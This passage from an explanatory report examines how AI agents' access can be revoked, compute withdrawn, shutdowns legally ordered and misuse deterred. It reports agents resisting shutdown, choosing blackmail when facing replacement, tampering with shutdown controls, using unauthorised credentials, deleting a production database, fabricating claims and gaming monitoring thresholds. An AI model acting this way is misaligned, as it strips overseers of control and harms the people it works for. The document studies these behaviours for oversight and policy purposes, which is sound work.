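PocketOS had good reason to revoke the token, since anyone else who found the file could have used it. But nobody could have revoked it in time, because the notices described earlier take minutes to reach every gateway and nobody had a reason to order a revocation until the database was gone. Kolt warns that enforcement may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed, and this agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

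The two responses also protect different people. Revoking the token protects PocketOS against that token, but another token with the same permissions on another developer's laptop still works. The 48-hour delay protects every Railway customer against every caller, including other copies of the same agent and people who mistype a command. It works without anyone having to identify the agent or establish why it acted.

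However, the delay leaves the agent's access intact and helps only if somebody notices within 48 hours. It also cannot recover data that an agent has copied elsewhere. Abdelwahab claims that the problem cannot happen again, which is fair for instant deletion by this route but too strong for anything broader. Railway published both accounts within days of the incident, which was too early to show whether destructive mistakes became rarer.

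A narrower token might have stopped the request. Ideally, PocketOS would have had one that could only change domains. Abdelwahab says that the right kind of token existed, but this isn't certain. Three of the four kinds differ in how much of an account they cover, from all of it down to a single environment, and he doesn't say that they differ in which actions they allow. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains in its production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the production database. The fourth kind, OAuth, allows finer permissions.

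### Withdrawing computing power, layer by layer

An agent whose token is revoked keeps running and can look for another, as the agent at PocketOS did, while withdrawing its computing power ends the process. Different companies control different layers of that computing power, and withdrawal at the lower layers is generally slower and less selective. The speeds in the first three rows below are rough and cover only the technical step after somebody has decided to act.

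| Layer | Who acts | How fast | What it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run | The developer or operator who started it | Seconds, if they can find every process | One agent or one training run |
| An account with a model host | The company that serves the model | Usually minutes | One customer, with all its agents |
| A cloud tenancy (a customer's rented machines and storage) | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | One customer, with all its other software |
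| A data centre or its network links | The data centre's operator or network companies | Longer if a court has to order it | One site |
| A chip licence | Whoever issues the licence | Up to the time left on the licence | One chip or group of chips |
| The electricity supply | The utility or grid operator | Possibly ineffective while backup power lasts | One site |

Developers have the most precise control over runs they started themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own in 2026. They can lose that control by licensing a model to another firm. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a model's weights, adapts them for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented space in a data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build, so when the agent begins breaking into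 hospitals and utilities, the developer can complain about a breach of contract, but it has no technical means of stopping the agent.

A model host can suspend the firm's account without affecting other customers, but this doesn't stop an agent whose operator runs the weights itself. In that case, a cloud company can close the operator's tenancy. The building-supplies firm could then lose its website and stock system along with the invoice agent. The cloud company also needs to know who the customer is, which depends on the checks it made when the customer opened the account.

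Under proposals for chip-level licensing, a processor would need to renew a digital licence at intervals and would stop or slow down without one. An authority could disable hardware anywhere by declining to renew its licence. With a 30-day licence, however, the agent could run for up to 30 more days, and the lapse would affect every program on the chip. No such scheme appears to be in use for AI chips. Nvidia's Sentry monitors what agents do, but it is not a licence that a regulator could let lapse.

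Colgan and colleagues treat cutting off the electricity as a last resort, the final of six steps that start with monitoring, because it is the costliest and least precise. Backup power may also keep a data centre running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. Finding the right building may be hard too, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly restart somewhere else, and acknowledge that some apparently can.

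### Who has the legal power to order it?

Most withdrawals need no legal order, because the firm controls its own agent and a provider can suspend a customer under its terms of service. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write these restrictions into their contracts in advance, so that customers expect them. Legal powers matter when the company with technical control refuses to act or disagrees that there is any danger.

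The European Union has the clearest powers over the most capable models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

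For AI systems built on such models, Article 79 gives the power to national authorities. An authority that finds that a system both breaches the Act and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Article 20 similarly requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. That duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an agent that pays invoices probably falls outside the high-risk categories. Like the rules for unsafe products, these provisions can remove a faulty system from the market, but they were not designed to stop a theft that is under way.

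The United States had no single comprehensive federal law on AI in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). But the government has used export controls to force a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign staff, but did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in the ninety minutes it had to comply, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

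In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Perez on the Law of Stop*, 2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez discusses this order alongside the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Perez observes that neither stop relied on rules written for AI. The order was an export-control measure, and Hugging Face was a private company defending its own systems.

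Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. If private companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Ordinary misuse is easier to handle in court because the agent has an identifiable owner whom a judge can order to act.

Several American proposals would create more direct powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. It was still a bill in October. In November the governor of California published recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses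 to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could then challenge it in court. California's legislature would first have to create this power.

Critics of these plans disagree about what is missing. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. The California report addresses some of the practical steps. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies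 would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers and let independent experts test them regularly. The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

None of these government powers, existing or proposed, would help the finance manager much, because they concern whole models or systems, and mostly catastrophic or product-safety risks. The firm, its bank, its providers and perhaps the police would deal with the theft of €18,400.

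### What a mistaken withdrawal costs

A withdrawal does some harm even when it is justified. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break the applications that customers have built on it, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. The harm grows as more people depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many customers could have come to rely on either. To reduce the harm, O'Brien and colleagues suggest arranging fallback systems in advance and keeping a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when others lose it. They also recommend exceptions in service contracts, so that companies don't face pressure to restore a dangerous model because they promised uninterrupted service.

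The June order restricted foreigners, but customers in the United States also lost two models because nobody could target the measure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The model had been unavailable for 19 days. The government's concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safety restrictions. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports Anthropic's objection that it had seen no evidence of a broad or universal one. A company or official who can separate users before an order comes has a much less disruptive option.

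A suspension is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, *L* the loss that a suspension would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of the suspension, then *p* must be greater than *c*/*L*. Suppose that holding one payment for a person to check costs €20, and the possible loss is €18,400. The finance manager should hold the payment if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that something is wrong. If suspending the firm's whole account with its provider for a day would cost €9,200, she should be more than 50% sure. So software can reasonably apply narrow, reversible measures by itself on weak evidence, but a person should usually decide on broad ones. When further losses could follow quickly, *L* is larger and the threshold falls.

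Few organisations seem to automatically block agents that exceed their scope. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, 11% said they block the action automatically, 38% said they require a person's approval, and 24% said they log it. Requiring approval also stops the action, at least temporarily, so the 11% is less alarming than the alliance's press release makes it sound. Logging is weaker because it lets the action proceed. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in finding gaps.

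Speed also looks like a problem. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a different survey, in which only 32% of companies could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, and 55% needed hours. Both surveys relied on respondents' accounts of their own systems and did not test whether the controls work.

Automatic blocking is technically hard because misuse can look like authorised activity to security software. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a supplier twice using a genuine login. To identify the second payment as wrong, the software would need information about the agent's task as well as its permissions.

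### Giving access back

A revocation that follows a false alarm should end quickly. After real misuse, the firm needs some reason to think that the cause is gone before it restores access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a formal process for approving a model's return, with extensive tests that ideally involve outsiders, and an extremely high bar for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. In their scenario of a model attacked through prompts, the attackers develop those prompts with another company's leaked model. The company under attack obtains a copy of the leaked model, trains its defences against it, and restores service only after checking that the attacks now fail. The California proposal would require the state to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

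For the invoice agent, the equivalent of that test is to feed it the original PDF, and many variations on it, while the banking tool only pretends to pay. The firm could then restore access in stages:

1. The agent reads invoices and checks them, without paying.
2. It prepares payments, and a person releases them.
3. It pays up to €500 by itself.
4. It returns to its old limit of €20,000.

Each stage produces only limited evidence for the next. If the agent prepares 300 payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (a common rule of thumb, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of clean trials). That estimate also assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a fraudster can keep trying new wording until something works, so hijacking needs its own tests.

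The same stages can serve as graduated sanctions, in which an agent loses a little access after a first offence and more after repeated ones. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designed such a scheme for agents that jointly maintain a store of knowledge. Since many agents, like the invoice agent, start each session afresh, Johnson concludes that the system has to enforce sanctions as access controls rather than rely on the agent to learn from them. The scheme also treats a malfunctioning agent differently from a hostile one. In a simulation with 100 agents, the scheme as a whole did better than simple majority voting, but the simulation never used the sanctions, so nobody has yet shown that they work.

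The way he calculates reputation scores shows how restoration rules can go wrong. Each agent has a count of good outcomes, *α*, and a count of bad ones, *β*, which includes sanctions. Both start at 1. The agent's score is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and higher scores unlock more rights. While an agent is inactive, both counts shrink at the same rate, so its score stays the same but is based on less evidence.

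An agent with *α* = 6 and *β* = 14 has a score of 0.3. Suppose it needs 0.6 to get its rights back. If it continues immediately, it needs 15 good outcomes in a row. Waiting alone does not restore its rights, but after 100 idle rounds, at the rate of decay in the simulation, it needs only 6. If it registers under a new name instead, it starts at 0.5 and passes 0.6 after a single good outcome. The main obstacle to a sanctioned agent returning this way is the minimum number of interactions required before a new agent counts as established.

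## Can the prospect of losing access deter an AI agent?

The building-supplies firm could add a warning to the invoice agent's instructions that it will permanently lose the banking tool if it pays an account nobody has verified. The warning takes almost no effort to add and, unlike revocation, could prevent the first wrong payment as well as later ones. But it works as deterrence only if the agent responds to the prospect of losing the tool, and not merely to a clearer rule.

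### What deterrence requires

Deterrence works on an actor that knows the rule, expects that it might be caught breaking it, values what it would lose, and bears the loss itself. An accounts clerk with a salary and a banking password meets all four conditions. Whether an AI agent meets them depends mostly on what it keeps from one session to the next, though a model still in training is a different case.

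| Condition | Agent without memory across sessions | Agent with memory | Model under training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | Only if each prompt states it | Yes, if its notes record the rule or an earlier sanction | Unnecessary, because penalties change the weights directly |
| Expects detection | Only from what the prompt says | It can learn from past sanctions how often they follow | Unnecessary, but penalties must arrive often enough to affect training |
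| Values what it would lose | Only if its current task depends on later access | If its goal continues beyond the session | The training software treats the penalty as a loss |
| Bears the loss | Usually not, because the session ends first | Partly, because later sessions inherit both the goal and the restriction | The weights change, and so does every copy made from them afterwards |

Without memory, the invoice agent fails the last condition. The firm can repeat the warning in every prompt, but the penalty still comes after the offending instance has finished. Long sessions are an exception, because an agent that works for many hours on one task can lose a tool partway through, and the instance that broke the rule then has to continue without it.

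An agent with memory can learn about past sanctions, but a note that the firm removed the banking tool after an unverified payment matters in the next session only if the agent's goal then depends on the tool. The firm may also delete that note when it cleans up after a hijacking, since it has good reason to delete all notes from the session in which the agent read the fraudster's PDF.

A penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't recognise the violation. The invoice agent can have the rule and the warning in its prompt and still pay the fraudster if it mistakes the white text for the finance manager's approval.

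### How large does the loss have to be?

The economic theory of deterrence compares what an actor gains from a violation with what it can expect to lose. Suppose that access is worth *v* a day to an agent, and that the agent can gain *g* today by breaking a rule. With probability *p*, somebody catches it and ends its access permanently from tomorrow. The agent values a benefit tomorrow at *δ* times the same benefit today, where *δ* is less than 1. Its future access is then worth

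*V* = *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + … = *δv*/(1 − *δ*).

If the agent complies, it keeps *V*. If it breaks the rule, it gains *g* but keeps its access only when nobody catches it, so it can expect *g* + (1 − *p*)*V*. Complying is better if *V* is greater than that sum, which simplifies to *g* < *pV*.

With *v* = 10, *δ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.3, future access is worth 990 and the threshold is 297, so the agent should pass up a gain of 250 but take one of 400. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Lowering *δ* to 0.98 cuts the threshold to 147, and the agent should then take the gain of 250 as well.

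| Assumptions | Value of what the agent would lose | Largest gain the threat can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 10, *δ* = 0.99, *p* = 0.3 | 990 | 297 |
| Detection falls to *p* = 0.1 | 990 | 99 |
| The agent loses access for only 30 days | 258 | 77 |
| *δ* falls to 0.9 | 90 | 27 |
| The agent has one more day of service | 9.9 | 3 |
| The session ends today, or *v* = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discount factor *δ* reflects both impatience and the chance that the agent will still be in use tomorrow. An agent with a 99% chance of remaining in use each day can expect about 100 more days of service. If the firm has already scheduled the agent's replacement, the threat of revocation loses most of its deterrent effect. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't get equivalent access elsewhere. If it could, it would lose less from revocation.

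It is harder to say what *v* means for an agent. If the invoice agent saves the firm €10 of office work a day, the firm loses that saving when it removes the tool. The prospect of this loss may make the firm more careful, but then the threat has deterred the firm rather than the agent. In training, *v* could stand for the points that the training software awards, but a deployed model doesn't collect them.

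The most useful interpretation of *v* is how much continued access contributes to the agent's current goal. An agent told to keep all suppliers paid for a year would fail at most of its task if it lost the banking tool in January. An agent told to settle one invoice needs the tool only until the payment goes through. After that, *v* is zero, so the prospect of losing the tool later gives the agent no reason to avoid misusing it now.

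### Does an agent have anything to lose?

Kolt's doubt that AI agents care about money or freedom means that *v* may be zero. He cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever their programming specifies. He also warns against building in self-interest, and resistance to shutdown is not his only reason. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. For example, an invoice agent that valued its own computing budget might skip a slow check on a supplier to conserve that budget.

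Penalties also don't correct a lack of competence, which Kolt says causes much of the harm. If a customer-service agent misstates company policy in a case it hasn't encountered before, threatening to take away its tools won't make it more accurate.

Arbel and colleagues, who argue that sanctions can deter competent agents, propose a source of *v* that does not depend on human-like self-interest. An agent needs money, energy and especially computing power to achieve any goal, and it cannot run at all without computing power. Even an agent that aims only to settle invoices would have a reason to protect its access, because it could settle fewer invoices if it lost that access.

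This argument is strongest for agents that pursue stable goals over long periods and control their own resources. Few agents fit that description, but Arbel and colleagues propose new legal arrangements to create ones that would. Kolt's objection is stronger for an ordinary agent that completes a task and stops. The two positions are therefore largely compatible, but they differ on whether it is wise to make agents more sensitive to their own losses.

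The firm would struggle to choose the right penalty even for a long-running agent. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's goals come from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes this mixture. The finance manager can estimate what the banking tool is worth to the firm, but she has no comparable way to find out what it is worth to the agent (*v*), so she can't tell whether a threat is large enough to deter it.

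In 2024 the legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor proposed deterrence-style measures for harm that AI systems cause autonomously. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) took up this proposal in *Deviant Machines*, after comparing theories of crime with 18 incidents in which AI agents departed from their rules without human direction. Classical deterrence requires an offender that anticipates a sanction, and they found no equivalent of this in the incidents. The consequences also fell entirely on developers, their testing partners and the victims, rather than on the agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that if developers can sanction a model only through penalties in training, those penalties may teach it to conceal misconduct.

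A collection of incidents cannot show that threats never work, because it leaves out agents that refrained from misuse. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their record includes no cases where agents stayed within the rules. Testing whether penalties prevent violations requires experiments that include both agents that face penalties and agents that don't.

### Penalties during training

A developer could train a model on thousands of simulated invoices and subtract points whenever it pays an unverified account. This is correction, because the training software would change the model itself, adjusting its weights to make such payments less likely. No instance would need to know about the penalty or expect it, and the deployed model could behave differently even if nobody ever threatened it.

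Early evidence that such penalties work comes from pricing algorithms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues in which programs set prices for competing platforms that each served two groups of customers. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how valuable each action is and updates those estimates after seeing the result. Without intervention, they reliably learned to keep prices high without any explicit agreement, especially when customers benefited strongly from having other customers on the same platform.

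The researchers then added a penalty to the learning update whenever a platform's price exceeded the market average. As they increased the penalty, collusion fell sharply and approached zero. The penalty directly lowered the programs' estimates of the value of high prices, so the programs didn't have to understand that collusion was wrong or anticipate a fine.

This result does not carry over easily to revoking an AI agent's access. The software applied the penalty automatically whenever a price crossed the line, so detection was certain. The pricing programs also learned from each result, whereas a deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer trains a new version. Removing the invoice agent's banking tool changes those weights only if the developer obtains a record of the incident and trains on it. Idowu and colleagues therefore list penalties in training separately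 from capability sanctions, such as revoking an agent's right to call certain tools.

### Threats that an agent reads

A deployed model can still react to a penalty described in its prompt. Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) with twelve language models, each acting as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company's chat system. The assistant had to choose a toner cartridge supplier and had instructions to keep costs down. A state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

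The researchers varied what the assistant read about enforcement and ran each version 25 times per model.

| Enforcement described in the prompt | Chance of an audit | Fine | Expected result of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The company saves money |
| Weak | "Unlikely" | $2,400 | The company saves money |
| Medium | "Possible" | $4,800 | The company roughly breaks even |
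| Strong | "Likely" | $7,200 | The company loses money |

When the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the weak threat reduced compliance in two Google models, from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. The strong threat brought Gemini 3 Flash back to 100%. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, still complied every time under the weak threat. With 25 trials, each percentage is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way, which is far too little to explain the drop in the two Google models.

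The weak threat seems to have led the models to treat a forbidden action as one they could take if they accepted the penalty. If they had only compared gains and losses, a weak threat should have worked slightly better than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The finance manager could therefore make misuse more likely by warning the invoice agent of a mild penalty that she is unlikely to impose. A plain rule with no threat attached may work better, depending on the model.

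News about enforcement also changed the models' behaviour. Under weak enforcement, telling the assistant that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the drop was statistically significant in only two models. Publicising a revocation might therefore influence other agents that read about it, even if the sanctioned agent has no memory of it.

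Ordinary work pressure could outweigh these effects. When the prompt presented the regulation as information rather than a command and described weak enforcement, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model after an employee cited an urgent deadline. An explicit instruction to obey the law regardless of what users asked raised compliance, but only Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely.

The company would have paid all these fines. The assistant would have lost neither money nor access, so the experiment measured how models weigh costs to their operator. It shows that an agent without memory can react to a threat in its prompt, but it doesn't show that the agent values its own future access.

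### Sanctions that fall on the agent

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closer to sanctioning agents themselves. In its simulation, two language models each ran a profit-seeking firm and decided every round how much of two goods to produce. This was a Cournot market, in which the total quantity firms produce determines the price. The firms could earn more by dividing the market, each specialising in one good. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of past results and kept their own notes, so they could learn from earlier sanctions.

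The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. Some agents had no restrictions. Others had a ban on collusion in their prompts, but nothing enforced it. For the third group, monitoring software checked for signs of collusion and could issue warnings, take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, or suspend the firm from the market. Every round, the agents read a notice that described their status, the penalties and how to recover.

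| Result | No restrictions | Written ban only | Announced and enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six model combinations tested, which suggests that enforcement can influence language-model agents when a prohibition alone does not.

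Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with an inequality similar to the one for revocation. Sanctions should deter collusion if *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose, for illustration, that collusion raises a firm's profit from 100 to 120 a round. A 35% fine would cost it 42, so competing is at least as profitable once the chance of a fine reaches 20/42, or about 48%. With a 100% fine, a chance of about 17% is enough.

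The experiment does not show that the threat alone changed the agents' behavior. The software took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. The agents may have changed course because they had read about the penalties, because they had already paid them, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group that reads about penalties but never receives them, and another that pays fines without any warning.

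The experiment also provides little evidence about losing access, because nearly all the enforcement consisted of warnings and fines. The software suspended firms only 12 times and blocked another 244 suspension requests because the suspected collusion had not lasted long enough. It looked for market concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. Some agents may therefore have learned to stay below its thresholds while still cooperating in ways it didn't track. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

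The results are still relevant to Kolt's objection because the agents did not need a natural desire for money. Their task already made profit the goal, and fines reduced profit. An operator can make a penalty matter in the same way by giving an agent a long-term goal that the penalty would obstruct, but this works only while the agent pursues that goal. The threat of losing a tool would not deter the single-task invoice agent, which no longer needs the tool.

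Deterrence also assumes that an agent can estimate its chances reasonably well. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examined merchants run by language models in a marketplace where complaints lower a merchant's reputation. To protect honest merchants from false complaints, the system ignores complaint rates below a set level. A perfectly calculating liar could stay at that level by fabricating this share of its claims:

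*f*\* = *m* × *p*<sub>false</sub>/(*p*<sub>det</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>det</sub> is the chance that a false claim leads to a complaint, *p*<sub>false</sub> is the chance that an honest claim does, and *m* is the safety margin above the normal rate of false complaints. For example, with *m* = 0.5 and *p*<sub>false</sub> = 5%, the liar could fabricate about 3% of its claims if *p*<sub>det</sub> is 80%, but 10% if it is 30%. Poorer detection therefore lets a calculating agent misbehave more without a penalty.

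An actual language model told to exploit the tolerated range did much worse than the perfect liar. It fabricated at rates of 47% to 77%, and its reputation collapsed. The penalty worked as designed, but the model still harmed consumers much more than the perfect liar would have. A threat that would restrain a competent agent can fail to restrain one that misjudges how much it can get away with.

Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions can also make agents so cautious that they avoid legitimate cooperation. If the invoice agent would lose its banking tool after one wrong payment but faced no consequence for leaving bills unpaid, its safest choice would be to pay nobody. The firm would then have to penalise unjustified delays too, or let the agent refer doubtful invoices to a person without counting the referrals as failures.

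### Could a threatened agent resist?

Threatening to revoke an agent's access can also give it a reason to block the revocation. In the earlier calculation, future access was worth 990. If it were worth more, the threat could deter larger violations, but the agent would also gain more by blocking the revocation. This is the danger behind Kolt's warning about agents that value their own interests. An agent that can interfere with the gateway, threaten the finance manager or obtain another credential may do that instead of complying.

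In 2025 Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in simulated companies. Some chose blackmail or leaked information when they faced replacement, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. However, the companies were fictional and the threat was explicit. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, note that changing whether models appeared to be in a test also affected their behaviour. The scenarios show that models could respond to a threat in this way, but not how often deployed agents would.

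Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests of resistance to shutdown. One study found high rates of sabotage when models had to solve simple maths tasks before a shutdown. A later analysis attributed much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions. A model that treats finishing the task as its most important instruction may disable a shutdown without placing any value on its own survival.

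To reduce these problems, the researchers designed seven more ordinary office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one task, an agent had to submit an analysis before its virtual machine closed, and it could request more time or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it could fix a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without permission. The researchers ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times each, for 1,680 runs.

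The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the agents that success was critical did not change the rate, and adding an existential framing changed it by only half a percentage point. These results do not fit well with the idea that stronger threats reliably provoke resistance, although the researchers did not threaten to punish the agents for misconduct.

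Whether the agent could complete its task legitimately made a large difference. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 of 210 runs (1.9%) to 37 of 210 (17.6%). Shortcuts were also less common when they did not help with the task, even if the rules permitted them. This gives some support to Arbel and colleagues' view that agents respond to what advances their goals, whether or not they care about their own survival.

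These results come from short tasks in test environments, without live users or lasting consequences. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, but models may have had suspicions they didn't express. The overall 5.1% rate also depends on the mix of tasks and models, so it is not an estimate of how often workplace agents break rules.

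Revoking a tool can leave an agent with a task but no approved way to do it. If the finance manager removes the banking tool but leaves the instruction to settle every invoice, the agent may look for another route, such as a colleague's login or an unused credential. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Either adding an official way to report the obstacle or reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. When the finance manager revokes the banking tool, she should therefore also change the agent's task and tell it where to send invoices it can no longer pay.

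## Do account bans stop the people who misuse agents?

Losing access may not matter to an AI agent, but it usually matters to the person directing it. If the accounts clerk used the invoice agent to pay herself, the firm could take away her login and her job, because it knows who she is. A fraudster who rents the same model under a false name loses only an account. How much that hinders him depends on how quickly the provider finds the account and how quickly he can replace it.

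### What providers do when they find misuse

The usual response goes beyond closing one account. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which what appears to be a single Russian-speaking operator used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI disabled all the accounts it linked to this activity. It also gave industry partners indicators, traces such as internet addresses that help other companies recognise the same actor.

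Providers then change their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, the company uses each investigation to improve its detection and sometimes to train its models.

Banning an account and closing the accounts linked to it are both revocations. Sharing indicators revokes nothing by itself, but it may lead another company to ban the same actor. Adjusting detection is a correction if the new filter blocks a harmful request from any customer, because this changes the agent's environment so that the request no longer works. If the filter only flags suspicious accounts, it aids revocation by making the next ban faster. Neither kind of filter changes what the person misusing the agent wants to do.

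### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Some of the most detailed figures on banned accounts come from a dispute about copying models through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from distilling Claude and doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, so losing a typical account would have barely reduced their access.

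The companies got access through resellers that spread requests across large numbers of accounts, both on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which made the copying harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A ban can't recover the answers a company has already collected, so even a successful ban only limits further copying.

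These figures come from Anthropic, which had reasons to publicise them. It competes with the companies and used the findings to argue for tighter American export controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, treats the claims as allegations and reports that the reaction was notably sceptical, partly because Anthropic has faced accusations about how it collected its own training data.

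All three companies appear again in Anthropic's September report.

| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Over 23 million between May and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | A reselling service run through a shell company; no count |

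If the figures are even roughly right, the February bans did not stop these companies from using Claude. The larger numbers don't prove that copying increased, because the February figures cover unstated periods and a provider that looks harder will find more. Some of the later traffic was also of a different kind, since Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot were passing their own customers' questions to Claude.

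### What happened after the bans

The September report contains roughly forty cases. In most of them, Anthropic says it banned the accounts but doesn't say what the actor did next. The table lists the cases outside the February group that give some idea.

| Actor | What Anthropic did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models | Banned its accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down its relay networks | It had access again within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities |
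| Alibaba, accused of copying Claude on an even larger scale | Banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | It quickly moved its traffic to a second pool |
| A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Had already banned a large group of accounts | The reseller's logins came through the same relays as the banned group's |
| A consultant building a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Banned the account | The finished system kept running on local models |
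| A group developing guided weapons in Yemen | Banned its accounts | It had already built simulation software that works without Claude |

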